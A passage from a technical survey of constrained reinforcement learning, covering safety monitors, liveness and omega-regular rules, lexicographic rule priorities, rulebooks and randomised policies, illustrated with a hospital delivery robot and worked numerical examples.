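Looking one step ahead is also not always enough. When the delivery robot chooses the short route, the monitor is in "dry" and stays there, so the software allows the choice. The robot then steps in a spill with probability 0.2, and the software has no later decision to block. Quint and colleagues say their guarantee holds only if an action that avoids the violation is available in every situation, as it was in all their experiments. Otherwise the agent needs a model of the environment, or a barrier that gives the warning at the last decision where the violation can still be avoided.

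A penalty acts only during training, but blocking can also continue after deployment. Quint and colleagues therefore tested blocking in training only, in evaluation only, and in both. Blocking only in training is risky because the agent never experiences a violation, so its value estimate for a blocked action depends on what the network learned from other experience. If that estimate is high, the agent will take the action as soon as the block ends, and violations will return. Blocking only in evaluation avoids this problem but forces the agent to take second choices that it may never have practised.

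If the block stays on permanently, the agent may keep proposing forbidden actions and rely on the software to stop them. A designer can correct this without allowing any violations. If the monitor emits a cost of 1 only on the first violation, the total cost from that step onwards is exactly 1, so the software can train the cost critic on every blocked proposal with a target of 1.

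## Rules that require something to happen

All the methods so far need a step at which the monitor can detect a violation. A liveness rule such as "keep returning to the charger" (□◇charger) has no such step. A monitor that emits a cost only once the rule is certainly broken therefore never emits one, so a robot that leaves the charger immediately and never returns still satisfies a budget of zero.

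The designer could instead charge for every step away from the charger. Zhang and colleagues do something similar, since their monitors keep the cost of an unmet goal high until the agent reaches it. This works for a goal that the agent should reach once and soon, but not for a recurring goal. Suppose γ = 0.99 and each step away costs 1. A robot that visits the charger every 100 steps forever has a discounted cost of 98.4. A robot that sits on the charger for 200 steps and then leaves for good breaks the rule, but its discounted cost is only 13.4.

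### Adding a deadline

The simplest repair is to change the rule to "never go 500 steps without visiting the charger". This is a safety rule, so the monitor can emit a cost when the time runs out. The monitor needs about 500 states, but a neural network policy can take the step count as a single extra input.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, write such rules in metric interval temporal logic, which attaches a time window to each temporal operator. For a rule that requires repeated visits to two places, each within its own window, their automaton has only three states because the time limits are conditions on the transitions. In two of them, the next visit is still due, and the third is a sink that the automaton enters when a visit comes too late. They reward the agent for visits on time and test the method in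 two grids and a simulated office. A designer could turn the same automaton into a monitor by having it emit a cost of 1 when it enters the sink.

A deadline is stricter than the original rule. Suppose the robot always gets back to the charger eventually, and each return is on time with probability 0.999. It satisfies the original rule with probability one, but its chance of making 1,000 returns without being late is 37%, and on an endless run it is certain to be late eventually. If no policy does better, a budget of zero for late returns is impossible to meet. A resetting monitor and a budget on late returns per day would avoid this. For a battery, the deadline is probably closer to what the hospital wants than the original rule is.

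### Rules that a finite stretch can satisfy

Some rules only require something to happen once, such as "fetch the medicine, then take it to the ward". These rules are co-safe, meaning that every trace that satisfies one has a finite prefix after which nothing can undo the success. The monitor can't confirm failure at any step, but it can confirm success and emit a credit of 1 at that step. Without discounting, the expected credit is the probability of satisfying the rule, and the constraint requires this probability to be at least some threshold. If episodes end, the designer can instead assign a cost of 1 at the last step of each failed episode and set an ordinary budget.

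*Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies*, by Xuan and Wang, covers the case where the objective is also a co-safe rule. The agent maximises the probability of satisfying a rule φ and must satisfy a second rule ψ with probability at least τ.

In one example, τ is 0.9, φ requires the agent to reach a goal, and ψ requires it to visit a checkpoint. The agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. From the first, it can go straight to the goal, which it cannot leave, or try for the checkpoint. Each try succeeds with probability 0.1, and the agent returns to the first state either way. From the second, it must choose between the goal and the checkpoint, and either choice is final.

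The best policy in the first place is to try until the agent has visited the checkpoint and then go to the goal, which satisfies both rules with certainty. In the second place, the agent should choose the goal with probability 0.2 and the checkpoint with probability 0.8. The totals are

P(φ) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6

P(ψ) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9

The agent has to know whether it has already visited the checkpoint. A policy that depends only on the agent's position can come close by heading for the goal very rarely. If it heads for the goal with probability 0.001 at each step, it visits the checkpoint first 99% of the time and can reach a value of about 0.595, but it takes about 1,000 steps.

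Xuan and Wang supply the memory with a double product, whose states (s, q_φ, q_ψ) combine the environment state with the states of one automaton per rule. They prove that a stationary policy on the double product, one that depends only on the current state, is enough for an optimal solution. The policy has three parts:

- Until the agent satisfies either rule, it follows a policy that balances the two and may randomise.
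- Once it satisfies φ, it does whatever makes ψ most likely.
- Once it satisfies ψ, it does whatever makes φ most likely.

The switch loses nothing, because a co-safe rule, once satisfied, stays satisfied, and the agent can then concentrate on the other rule. Xuan and Wang show that, before the switch, a stationary policy can take each action in each state the same expected number of times as any other policy. Standard theory for constrained MDPs doesn't give this result, because it assumes discounting or a single set of final states. The policy used before the switch comes from a linear program like Altman's.

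One test used a grid of 20 cells in which the agent had to visit A and then B, while also reaching C with probability at least τ. Each move in the narrow corridors had a 0.2 probability of slipping into a barrier, which ended the attempt. The constraint was feasible up to τ = 0.64, which is 0.8², the chance of surviving two risky moves. Up to about τ = 0.21, the best policy for A and B alone already met the constraint. For higher thresholds, the agent randomised in only one cell. Each linear program took about 0.002 seconds to solve.

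### Visiting infinitely often

If neither a deadline nor a single success captures the rule, the designer can keep the rule as it is and require the agent to satisfy it with probability at least p on an endless run. This works for every omega-regular rule, meaning any rule that a finite automaton can check on infinite traces, including all of LTL. A Büchi automaton, the simplest kind, accepts a trace that makes it visit an accepting state infinitely often. The charger rule needs only two states, an accepting state for when the latest label is "charger" and another for when it is not.

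Some rules, such as "from some point on, stay at the charger forever", require a Büchi automaton to guess when the permanent stay begins. A limit-deterministic Büchi automaton guesses only when it jumps into a deterministic part, and the agent can make these jumps as extra actions. *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) used these automata in the first method that learns policies for omega-regular objectives without a model of the environment.

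The structure of the product makes the infinite condition manageable even though no simulation can run forever. An end component is a set of product states, with a choice of allowed actions in each, such that an agent taking only those actions never leaves the set and can get from any state in it to any other. It is accepting if it contains an accepting state. An agent that picks among the allowed actions at random visits every state in the component infinitely often, with probability one. Every policy eventually settles into some end component, so the probability of satisfying the rule is the probability of settling into an accepting one.

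For the robot, the hospital floor with the charger on it is an accepting end component. Suppose there is also a loading bay whose door locks behind the robot. Once the robot enters the bay, it can never satisfy the charger rule again, so a designer who knows the floor plan could assign a cost for the violation at that step. If the robot instead stays on the floor and never visits the charger, there is no step at which the rule becomes impossible to satisfy.

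### Two recurring rules

*Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (Wagner, Witzman and Ong, 2025) studies agents that should maximize the probability of visiting one set of states infinitely often, while visiting another set infinitely often with probability at least q. Two small examples show which policies this requires.

In the first example, the agent must avoid a forbidden state forever with probability at least q = 0.9. It can wait or leave, and leaving leads permanently to either the target or the forbidden state, with equal probability. The best policy leaves with a total probability of 0.2, so it reaches each of these states with probability 0.1. No stationary policy can do this, because an agent that leaves with any positive probability at each step is certain to leave eventually. A mixture policy can do it by always waiting in 80% of runs and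 always leaving in the other 20%.

In the second example, the agent moves between a hub and two rooms, and each of the two rules requires it to keep visiting a different room. A deterministic stationary policy always chooses the same room. With q = 0.9, a mixture of such policies satisfies the objective with probability at most 0.1. An agent that alternates between the rooms satisfies both rules with certainty.

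Wagner and colleagues prove that these two difficulties are the only ones. Whenever some policy meets the constraint, there is an optimal mixture of two stationary policies that may randomise at each step. There is also an optimal mixture of two deterministic policies that use one extra bit of memory to record which of the two sets the agent visited last. The proof collapses each of the largest end components into a single state, which reduces the problem to reaching the right components.

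In another of their examples, the agent must satisfy the constraint with probability at least 0.9. One action leads with probability 0.75 to a region where the agent can satisfy both the constraint and the objective, and otherwise to a dead end. The other action leads to a region where the agent can satisfy only the constraint. The best policy takes the first action in 40% of runs, so it satisfies the constraint with probability 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 = 0.9 and the objective with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3.

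If the constraint must hold almost surely, the agent doesn't need to mix policies. Each policy in a mixture would have to satisfy the constraint almost surely by itself, so the agent can use the better of the two. A single stationary policy is then optimal, and so is a deterministic policy with one bit of memory.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) translates a single rule into an ordinary reward. A reward machine produces a long-run average reward, and any policy that maximises this average is also optimal for the rule. Wagner and colleagues show that the method fails if the designer translates the objective and the constraint separately and then uses a standard algorithm for constrained MDPs.

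The counterexample has two states, and the agent can stay or switch. The objective is to keep visiting the first state, and the constraint is to almost surely keep visiting the second. Any agent that keeps switching satisfies both. But the reward machine for the constraint gives full reward for only one way of satisfying it, moving to the second state and staying there, and permanently penalises leaving. This is harmless when the constraint is the only rule, because staying is one of the best policies. When the objective also has a reward machine, every policy that earns the full reward for the constraint earns nothing for the objective and violates it.

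### What samples can establish

Small errors in the estimated probabilities have little effect on an ordinary budget, but they may determine whether a robot can satisfy a rule that something must happen infinitely often. Suppose the door to the charger sticks and opens with probability p on each try. If p is positive, however small, a robot that keeps trying gets through infinitely often with probability one. If p is zero, it never does. If p is one in a million, the robot has about a 90% chance of failing on all of its first 100,000 tries, and the data would then look the same as data from a locked door. An agent that maximises an average reward can ignore such a door because the door changes the average by very little.

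For this reason, no algorithm can guarantee a good policy after a finite number of samples if it knows only the size of the MDP. Wagner and colleagues cite two results from 2022 on this point. They offer a guarantee for a learner that knows more and has a simulator it can query from any state. The number of samples for each state and action grows as

1/p + B/ε²

up to logarithmic factors, where p is a lower bound on certain nonzero transition probabilities, B limits the average time before the agent settles into its long-run behaviour, and ε is the tolerated error. With B = 50 and ε = 0.05, the second term is 20,000. The first is 1,000 if p is 0.001 and a million if p is one in a million. They also prove that no method can do much better, so the designer has to supply a credible p. The translation to average rewards avoids this requirement but guarantees an optimal policy only in the limit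 of endless learning.

### Why the robot puts off charging

If the agent maximises an ordinary reward instead of a second rule, there may be no best policy at all. Zeitler, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints*, give an example that fits the delivery robot well. Suppose each delivery takes two steps and earns 1, and the robot must eventually go to the charger, where it stays and earns nothing more. With discount factor γ, making k deliveries first earns

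γ(1 − γ²ᵏ)/(1 − γ²)

For γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 43.1 after 100 deliveries and approaches 49.7 as the number of deliveries k grows. One more delivery always earns more, but a robot that never stops delivering breaks the rule, so no optimal policy exists. For pure safety rules, an optimal policy exists whenever some policy satisfies the rule.

Zeitler and colleagues prove that a policy can get as close as desired to the highest reward while satisfying any omega-regular rule with probability one. The agent maximises reward for the first k steps, avoiding only states from which it could no longer satisfy the rule with probability one, and then switches to a policy that satisfies the rule. The loss is at most r_max γᵏ⁺¹/(1 − γ), where r_max is the highest reward per step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and r_max = 1, switching after 916 steps keeps the loss to at most 0.01.

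The resulting policy satisfies "keep returning to the charger" with probability 1 but ignores the charger for its first 916 steps. Discounting gives early rewards the most weight, while the rule depends only on the distant future, so the reward and the rule hardly conflict. This is a strong argument for a deadline whenever the hospital cares about when the robot returns.

For training, Zeitler and colleagues turn the infinite condition into a finite one. From a certain step on, each visit to the required states has a small probability of ending the task successfully, so frequent visits improve the agent's chances. If the episode ends without success, the agent receives a large penalty. In their aircraft tests, the penalty is r_max/((1 − γ)γᵀ) for episodes of length T, so even after discounting it equals the highest possible total reward.

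An aircraft followed a leader and earned reward for each step in which it used an experimental controller instead of a safe one. It had to reach a target region without collisions. In the third scenario, two aircraft had to keep visiting the region but could not safely be there together. The table gives the best saved policy's share of the maximum reward and its share of successful episodes.

| Method | One aircraft | With obstacles | Two aircraft |
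|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, safety penalty only | 78%, 2% | 94%, 20% | 99%, 0% |
| PPO, full penalty | 53%, 100% | 89%, 100% | 59%, 100% |
| SAC, full penalty | 49%, 100% | 93%, 100% | 100%, 0% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 41%, 100% | 24%, 0% | 23%, 12% |

Constrained policy optimization, which received a cost of 1 for breaking the rule, is the closest of the four methods to a constrained MDP with a monitor. It trained for about 2 million steps, compared with 8 million for the others, though its performance had levelled off in two scenarios. In the third, it sent both aircraft into the region at once, which sometimes succeeded and otherwise broke the safety rule.

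In a separate test, a satellite had to change orbit using as little fuel as possible. The best policies used 57% more energy than the theoretical optimum when the path was clear and 37% more when another satellite was in the way. The easier task should not need more energy, so the difference is probably due to noise in training.

### Rewarding progress through the automaton

Shah and colleagues look for the policy with the highest reward among those most likely to satisfy a temporal logic rule. They add λV to the expected reward, where V is a sum of bonuses for visits to accepting states. The first visit is worth γ, the second γ² and so on, however much time passes between them. A robot that returns every 500 steps therefore gets the same V as one that returns every 50. Their agents often ignored the rule when its bonus was rare.

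V only approximates the rule. At γ = 0.99, a robot that returns 300 times and then never again gets 95% of the maximum. Shah and colleagues prove that a large enough λ makes the agent maximise V, provided that every policy below the maximum falls short by at least some fixed amount. That condition fails if the agent can run an arbitrarily small risk of leaving for good, because the shortfall can then be arbitrarily small. Shah and colleagues describe the condition as sufficient but not necessary, and tune λ by experiment.

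Cycle experience replay makes the bonuses more frequent. Before training, software lists the paths through the automaton that lead to an accepting state and the cycles that return to one. After each episode, it checks how far the agent got along each and gives the bonuses for the one with the most progress. Suppose the task is to keep visiting a red, a green and a yellow region, and the agent has visited only red and green. On the path that takes the three regions one by one, it has completed two of three transitions and receives 1/3 for each. A path that requires yellow and green at the same time would give it only 1/2, so the software uses the first. In the harder environments, the agent also received credit for getting closer to the next region.

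The table gives the average number of visits to accepting states per episode, then the ordinary reward. The comparison method relabels whole trajectories, as in the section on cost critics.

| Environment | Cycle experience replay | Relabelled trajectories | Relabelled, no ordinary reward in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured regions on a plane | 2.0, 45.3 | 0.0, 103.4 | 0.8, 30.8 |
| Robot visiting four zones | 1.8, −27.8 | 0.0, −3.8 | 0.0, −2.7 |
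| Robot pressing two buttons | 2.6, 30.4 | 0.0, 118.8 | 0.6, 13.2 |

Removing the ordinary reward from the training on relabelled trajectories helped only a little, so distraction by that reward was not the only problem. Agents trained with two other shaping methods, designed for rules on finite traces, never reached an accepting state. The results do not show that any agent would keep visiting accepting states forever, since an agent that makes two visits in a finite episode could still stop after the third.

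On the plane, the agent never completed the task with λ at 100 or 200, but completed it about twice per episode at 300 and 400. Its ordinary reward fell from 69.6 to 37.2 as λ rose from 200 to 300. The delivery robot switched routes just as abruptly when its multiplier passed 20, so on the plane too a fixed λ may fail to produce an intermediate probability such as 0.9.

Later work has mostly tried to learn such rules from less experience. In *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Hau and Abate, 2026), the agent maintains a probability distribution over possible environments and plans by simulating runs in them. As soon as a simulated run enters a part of the automaton from which acceptance is impossible, the planner stops the run and assigns it a value of zero. The agent can thus recognise some violations before it commits them, and it broke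 the rule less often during training than agents without a model. But the method has no separate reward, so the agent does not have to weigh the rule against anything else.

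## Budgets or priorities when there are several rules

A hospital with several rules has to decide what the robot should do when it cannot follow them all. It can give each rule its own budget or rank the rules lexicographically, and the two methods can lead to opposite decisions. In a lexicographic ranking, a lower rule is used only to choose among policies that are equally good on every higher rule.

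Suppose a delivery robot has stopped in front of a fire door in a busy corridor. Its top rule is never to collide with a person, and its second is never to block the door. The robot can wait or proceed.

| Choice | Probability of a collision | Probability of blocking the door | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| wait | 0.0010 | 1 | 0 |
| proceed | 0.0011 | 0 | 10 |

Waiting ranks first in the lexicographic order because its collision probability is lower. The other two columns don't affect the choice, however large the reward for proceeding. With a budget on collisions and none on blocked doors, the choice depends on the size of the collision budget.

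| Budget for collisions | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | always proceed | 10 |
| 0.00105 | proceed half the time | 5 |
| 0.0010 | always wait | 0 |
| 0.0005 | none | |

The last budget has no solution, since both choices exceed it. The order still returns waiting, the less dangerous of the two.

### A strict order as a budget

Ranking collisions first has the same effect as setting their budget to the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve, here 0.0010. The hospital is unlikely to know this number. If it uses an estimate of 0.00101, the robot proceeds in 10% of its episodes, and if it uses 0.00099, no policy meets the budget. The hospital would need about 840,000 episodes of each choice for the difference between the two measured collision rates to be two standard errors.

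At this minimum, Slater's condition fails and the multiplier λ can never fall, just as with a budget of zero. Proceeding earns 10 more than waiting and adds 0.0001 to the expected cost, so the robot waits only if λ exceeds

10/0.0001 = 100,000

A robot that always proceeds exceeds the budget by 0.0001, so with a step size of 1, λ would take a billion rounds to reach the required value.

Training with a single infeasible budget has the same result. With a budget of 0.0005, λ rises without limit, and once it passes 100,000 the robot waits. But if the designer caps λ at 10,000, the robot keeps proceeding.

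### Budgets that conflict

Several budgets can be infeasible together even if each is feasible alone. If the hospital allows 0.00105 collisions and 0.4 blocked doors per episode, the first budget requires the robot to wait at least half the time, and the second lets it wait at most 40% of the time. With one multiplier per rule, both multipliers keep rising, and the scale of the costs and the step sizes determine which budget the robot exceeds. If the step sizes are equal, the robot eventually waits about 40% of the time. It then almost exactly meets the door budget but exceeds the collision budget by only 0.00001, which hardly raises the collision multiplier.

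Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe a way to rank the budgets by priority. The designer checks whether the top budget is feasible alone, then adds the others in order until the set becomes infeasible. With K objectives, this means solving at most about K constrained MDPs. Here, the robot would keep the collision budget and block the door as rarely as that budget allows, so it would wait exactly half the time.

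The result is a thresholded lexicographic order, in which improvements on a rule stop counting once the rule reaches its threshold. Tercan and Prabhu distinguish thresholds, such as "get there in 30 minutes", from slacks, such as "take at most 20% longer than the fastest route". Setting a slack doesn't require knowing in advance what is achievable. In the corridor, a slack of 0.0001 on collisions would let the robot proceed.

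### Learning with a lexicographic order

In 1998, Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári adapted Q-learning to thresholded orders. The agent learns a separate value function for each objective. In each state, it keeps the actions whose value for the top objective reaches the threshold, then narrows these down using the second objective, and so on. The last objective has no threshold, so the agent picks the remaining action with the highest value for it.

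Tercan and Prabhu explain that this method has no convergence guarantee because the recursion behind Q-learning does not hold for thresholded orders. One known failure occurs when rewards or costs arrive during an episode, because the values count only future ones. A robot allowed to break a rule twice per episode therefore still acts as if it had two violations left after using both. Adding the remaining budget to the state would track how many it has left.

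They also found a new failure in tasks where the top objective is to reach a goal and the second is to avoid bad places on the way. The agent receives a reward only at the goal, and the threshold equals that reward. With discounting, only the final step reaches the threshold, so at every earlier step the agent ignores the second objective and goes through the bad places. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold because the agent can always go to the goal later, so it may never get there.

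Their alternative adjusts the policy directly to improve the most important objective still below its threshold, taking only steps that should not harm the objectives above it. In small mazes, it could solve both kinds of problem, but not reliably. It reached 90% success in 7 of 10 training runs when costs arrived along the way, and in 4 of 10 when the top objective was to reach a goal.

*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) proves convergence for a strict order without thresholds. The agent keeps every action whose value for the top objective is within a tolerance τ of the best, then does the same among the remaining actions for the next objective. The tolerance must be positive, since otherwise tiny estimation errors would break ties and the second objective would never count. It must also be smaller than the gaps between the actions'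 values, which nobody knows in advance. For the robot in the corridor, τ must be less than 0.0001.

With a larger tolerance τ, the loss on the top objective is still at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.0001 and γ = 0.99, this bound is 0.01, ten times the collision probability of waiting. A similar bound holds for the second objective but not for lower ones.

Another of their algorithms uses multipliers to maximise each objective while keeping every higher-priority one within τ of the best value it has reached so far. A positive τ ensures that some policy meets these constraints with room to spare, as Slater's condition requires, and τ shrinks towards zero during training.

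Skalse and colleagues compared these algorithms with three constrained methods on three tasks. In a grid with unsafe squares and random movement, the lexicographic version of DQN was the safest agent but earned no reward. Two lexicographic policy gradient methods were about as safe as the better constrained methods and earned more reward. In a driving task with dense traffic, every method collided about as often as an agent acting at random, though the lexicographic ones still learned to earn more reward. They call this failing gracefully. In a hospital it seems worse than that, because a priority order sets no limit that would show the robot has failed on its top rule.

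### Ranking temporal logic rules

*Multi-objective ω-Regular Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2023) ranks rules about infinite traces and measures each one by the probability of satisfying it. In one example grid, a robot has to patrol a pair of fields forever, never enter a dangerous field, and visit a charging field at least once. Each move takes it one or two fields, with equal probability. The table gives the probability that the learned policies satisfied each rule.

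| Priorities | Patrol | Avoid danger | Charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| patrol, then danger, then charge | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| danger, then patrol, then charge | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| patrol, then danger and charge equally | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In a smaller grid, the robot cannot patrol without eventually entering danger. With patrolling and avoiding danger as the top two rules, the robot has probability 1 of satisfying whichever is ranked first and probability 0 of satisfying the other.

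To learn these policies with ordinary Q-learning, the method combines the rules' automata and records which of them have reached an accepting transition. The agent decides when to "cash in" this record. Each time it does so, the run ends with a small probability and pays the total weight of the recorded rules. Hahn and colleagues prove that weights can enforce the order if each one is at least

1 + 1/p_min

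times the next, where p_min is the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to any rule's probability. For the two rules in the corridor, p_min is 0.0001, so the factor is 10,001. If the weights are 10,001 and 1, the expected penalties are 11.001 for waiting and 11.0011 for proceeding. The order is correct, but a learner would have to detect a difference of about one part in 100,000. In the grids, the gaps between policies were much larger, and factors of 10 or 20 were enough.

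Kazemi, Perez and colleagues give such a rule priority over an ordinary reward. Their agent maximises its long-run average reward among the policies most likely to satisfy the rule. The method covers rules that stay satisfied when any finite stretch of behaviour is added at the start, such as "keep returning to the charger".

### Computing the penalties

For norms on finite traces, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) calculate the penalties instead of setting them by trial and error. An ordered normative restraining bolt is a ranked list of violation formulas. To turn the ranking into penalties, the software first uses convex hull value iteration to find every policy that is optimal for some set of positive penalties. Then a linear program finds the smallest penalties for which the policy that respects the ranking beats all the others by a margin ε.

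For the robot in the corridor, with penalties r₁ for a collision and r₂ for blocking the door, the linear program has one constraint:

0.0001r₁ ≥ 10 + r₂ + ε

The smallest solution has r₁ just above 100,000 and r₂ close to zero. The second rule gets almost no penalty because it favors proceeding, which the ranking rules out.

They prove that a policy that respects the ranking always exists, and that any policy optimal under the computed penalties respects it. If the norms don't conflict, such a policy minimises the discounted number of violations of each norm. As with discounted budgets, later violations count for less.

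In their test of conflicting norms, the merchant had to reach the market before sunset and, as a lower priority, avoid dangerous areas. The computed penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, so the more important norm had the smaller penalty. Reaching the market also earns money, which probably explains why a small penalty was enough to enforce the deadline. The merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid and went around the other, although the route through that area offered more resources.

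Since the agent learns a separate value function for each norm, the designer can also switch norms on and off without retraining. In another test, a ban on cutting wood had an exception that took effect after 15 steps. The merchant left the first tree alone and cut the second. In general, though, value functions learned under one set of norms are only a starting point for another, so the resulting policy may not be optimal.

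Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) reports that the method won a distinguished paper award at IJCAI 2025, a large AI conference. Its main weakness is the time and memory its first step can require, because the number of policies to consider can grow exponentially with the number of states. For the two conflicting norms on a small map, the calculation took about 2.5 hours and up to 256 GB of memory.

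### The car that stays in the garage

In 2026, the same research group argued against strict orders. Their example is a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. If a parked car never collides, a strict order keeps it in the garage, because every trip carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues point out that where risk is unavoidable, the agent ignores all its lower norms and its task to avoid even a slight increase in risk. The objection applies to their own 2025 method, and the robot blocking the fire door behaves the same way.

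Their alternative keeps the ranking but weakens it. They score a policy by

average reward/highest possible reward + Σ bʷ⁽ⁱ⁾ × (1 − average violations of norm i/most possible)

where w(i) is the rank of norm i, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. A large enough b reproduces the strict order, but Neufeld and colleagues use b = 10, so that a large improvement on a lower norm can outweigh a small loss on a higher one. For the corridor, with ranks of 2 for collisions and 1 for the door, waiting has the higher score only if

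0.0001b² > b + 1

which requires b to be above about 10,001. With b = 10, the robot proceeds.

The agent trains with ordinary penalties rather than on this score. An automatic search tries 100 sets of penalties and keeps the one whose policies score best. In the merchant game, the search and the exact calculation produced different penalties but the same policy.

They also tested different values of b in Pac-Man, combining the ghost deadline, which had the higher rank, with the ban on eating ghosts and the permission to eat the blue one. Raising b reduced missed deadlines only slightly but made the agent eat many more forbidden ghosts. This supports the objection, at least for that game.

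The score has two weaknesses for a hospital. It sets no limit on violations of the top rule, so a large enough improvement elsewhere can outweigh any number of them. The search also evaluated each set of penalties on 5,000 games. Over 5,000 episodes, the robot in the corridor would have about 5 collisions if it waited and 5.5 if it proceeded, a difference too small for the search to detect.

### Rulebooks

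A designer may not want to rank every pair of rules. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed rulebooks for this case at the self-driving car company nuTonomy (*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, 2019). A rulebook is a set of rules whose ranking may be incomplete. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, there is a higher-ranked rule on which x scores better.

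In one rulebook example, a car meets an obstacle in its lane. It can stop, squeeze past within the lane, or cross the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. The top rule is not to get stuck. The next two rules, keeping a minimum distance from obstacles and staying in the lane, have no ranking between them. The lowest rule is to prefer short paths. Under these rules, stopping is the worst option and the shorter crossing is better than the longer one, but squeezing past is not ranked against either crossing. A designer can settle this later by ranking distance above lane keeping or the reverse.

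Censi and colleagues prove that three changes to a rulebook never reverse an existing strict preference: ranking two unranked rules, merging rules of equal rank into one score, and adding a new rule below all the others. A regulator could therefore fix the highest-ranked rules and leave the rest to manufacturers.

In one experiment, the planner of a car travelling at 9.5 m/s receives false reports of two vehicles about 12 metres ahead. The car may brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it needs almost 13 metres to stop and cannot avoid a collision. If all collisions count equally, it swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to slow down. If avoiding collisions that are its own fault takes priority, it stays in its lane and hits the reported vehicle there. A budget of zero collisions could not have decided between these options, because both exceed it. Rulebooks rank the options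 instead, so there is always at least one best option.

Graded scores make it especially important to decide when a rule is satisfied. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car that crosses the lane divider by up to a metre can have a score of 1 m. If lane keeping ranks high, a difference of a centimetre outweighs every lower rule, and the lower rules rarely affect the choice because exact ties are rare. Censi and colleagues avoid this in their overtaking experiment by giving the distance rule a score of zero once the car is far enough from the obstacle.

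A rulebook ranks outcomes, but the robot in the corridor has to choose between probabilities of outcomes. If the designer ranks policies by their average scores, waiting again comes first under a strict ranking. At the time of the 2019 paper, nuTonomy's rulebooks had about 15 rules, and Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the traffic rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200.

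### When each approach suits

A strict order works best when many policies tie on the top rule, because the lower rules then determine which one is chosen. For example, a robot that can avoid the ward has many routes with no wet entries, and the best of these depends on the lower rules. Ties can disappear in training, however, because a neural network policy with a softmax gives every action some probability. The designer then needs to set a tolerance above the resulting background risk.

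If every option carries some risk, a budget is better than a priority order, provided the hospital can say how much risk it accepts and some policy can meet that limit. For collisions, the hospital could start from the rate of its human porters. Skalse and colleagues recommend a priority order when the achievable level of safety is unknown. With a priority order, a first training run that only minimises collisions also gives an estimate of the lowest achievable rate.

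With several rules, giving each one a budget and ranking them by priority seems the safest default. The robot in the corridor could first keep collisions within a budget of 0.002, then keep door-blocking within a budget of zero, and finally maximize its reward. With this setup, it would proceed. If the corridor became so crowded that every option exceeded the collision budget, it would choose the one with the fewest collisions.

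## Randomized policies and judging whether a rule is kept

With a budget of 0.05, the delivery robot's best policy takes the short route in a quarter of its episodes and earns an average reward of 7. In 1,000 episodes, it makes about 250 risky trips and breaks the ward rule about 50 times. The policy meets its budget exactly, but whether it keeps the rule is less clear, because a safe route was available on each risky trip.

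### Why the best policy randomises

Altman's linear program has one equation for each product state and one inequality for each of K budgets. If the program has a solution, it has an optimal solution at a corner of the feasible region, and a corner has at most as many positive unknowns as there are equations and budgets combined. Each product state the agent reaches needs at least one positive unknown, because the agent must take some action there. At most K positive unknowns are left over, and each is an extra action in some state, so an optimal policy never needs to randomise in more than K states. Krishnamurthy (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the same bound, and *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves it for long-run averages.

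The delivery robot has one state and one budget, so both routes can have a positive probability. Without the budget, only one route needs a positive probability.

A policy that randomises in only one state may still randomise often, as when a robot passes the same junction all day and chooses its direction at random each time. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policy makes no random choices after a certain step.

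The agent can also randomize just once, at the start, by using a mixture policy. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2023), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery*, prove that for undiscounted costs and K budgets, a mixture of at most K + 1 deterministic policies is optimal under mild conditions. Fewer may be enough if the best policy does not use up every budget, since only the budgets it uses up count toward the number in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage* (2026).

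Ono, El Chamie and colleagues give an example with two paths in *Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2016). Path A costs 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, and path B costs 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. If the failure limit is 1%, a planner that must commit to one path has to choose A. Choosing between the paths with a fair coin flip lowers the average cost to 15, with a failure rate of exactly 1%. They prove that the gain from randomising equals the duality gap of the problem without it. For the delivery robot, the gain and the gap are both 1, since the reward is 7 with randomising and 6 without it.

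A fixed rule can replace the coin if the state includes a quantity that varies continuously. For example, the robot could take the short route whenever an order arrives in the first 15 seconds of a minute. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that deterministic policies achieve everything that random ones can when no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state.

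### Four ways to spend the same budget

Suppose the hospital's 20 robots make 50 deliveries each, 1,000 in all. The hospital can send a quarter of these deliveries by the short route in several ways.

| Scheme | Expected violations | Usual range | Violations per robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip on each delivery | 50 | 36 to 64 | about 2.5 each |
| Short route on every fourth delivery | 50 | 37 to 63 | about 2.5 each |
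| Five robots always take the short route | 50 | 37 to 63 | about 10 for each of the five, none for the rest |
| One draw decides for the whole fleet, for good | 50 | none, or about 200 | none, or about 10 each |

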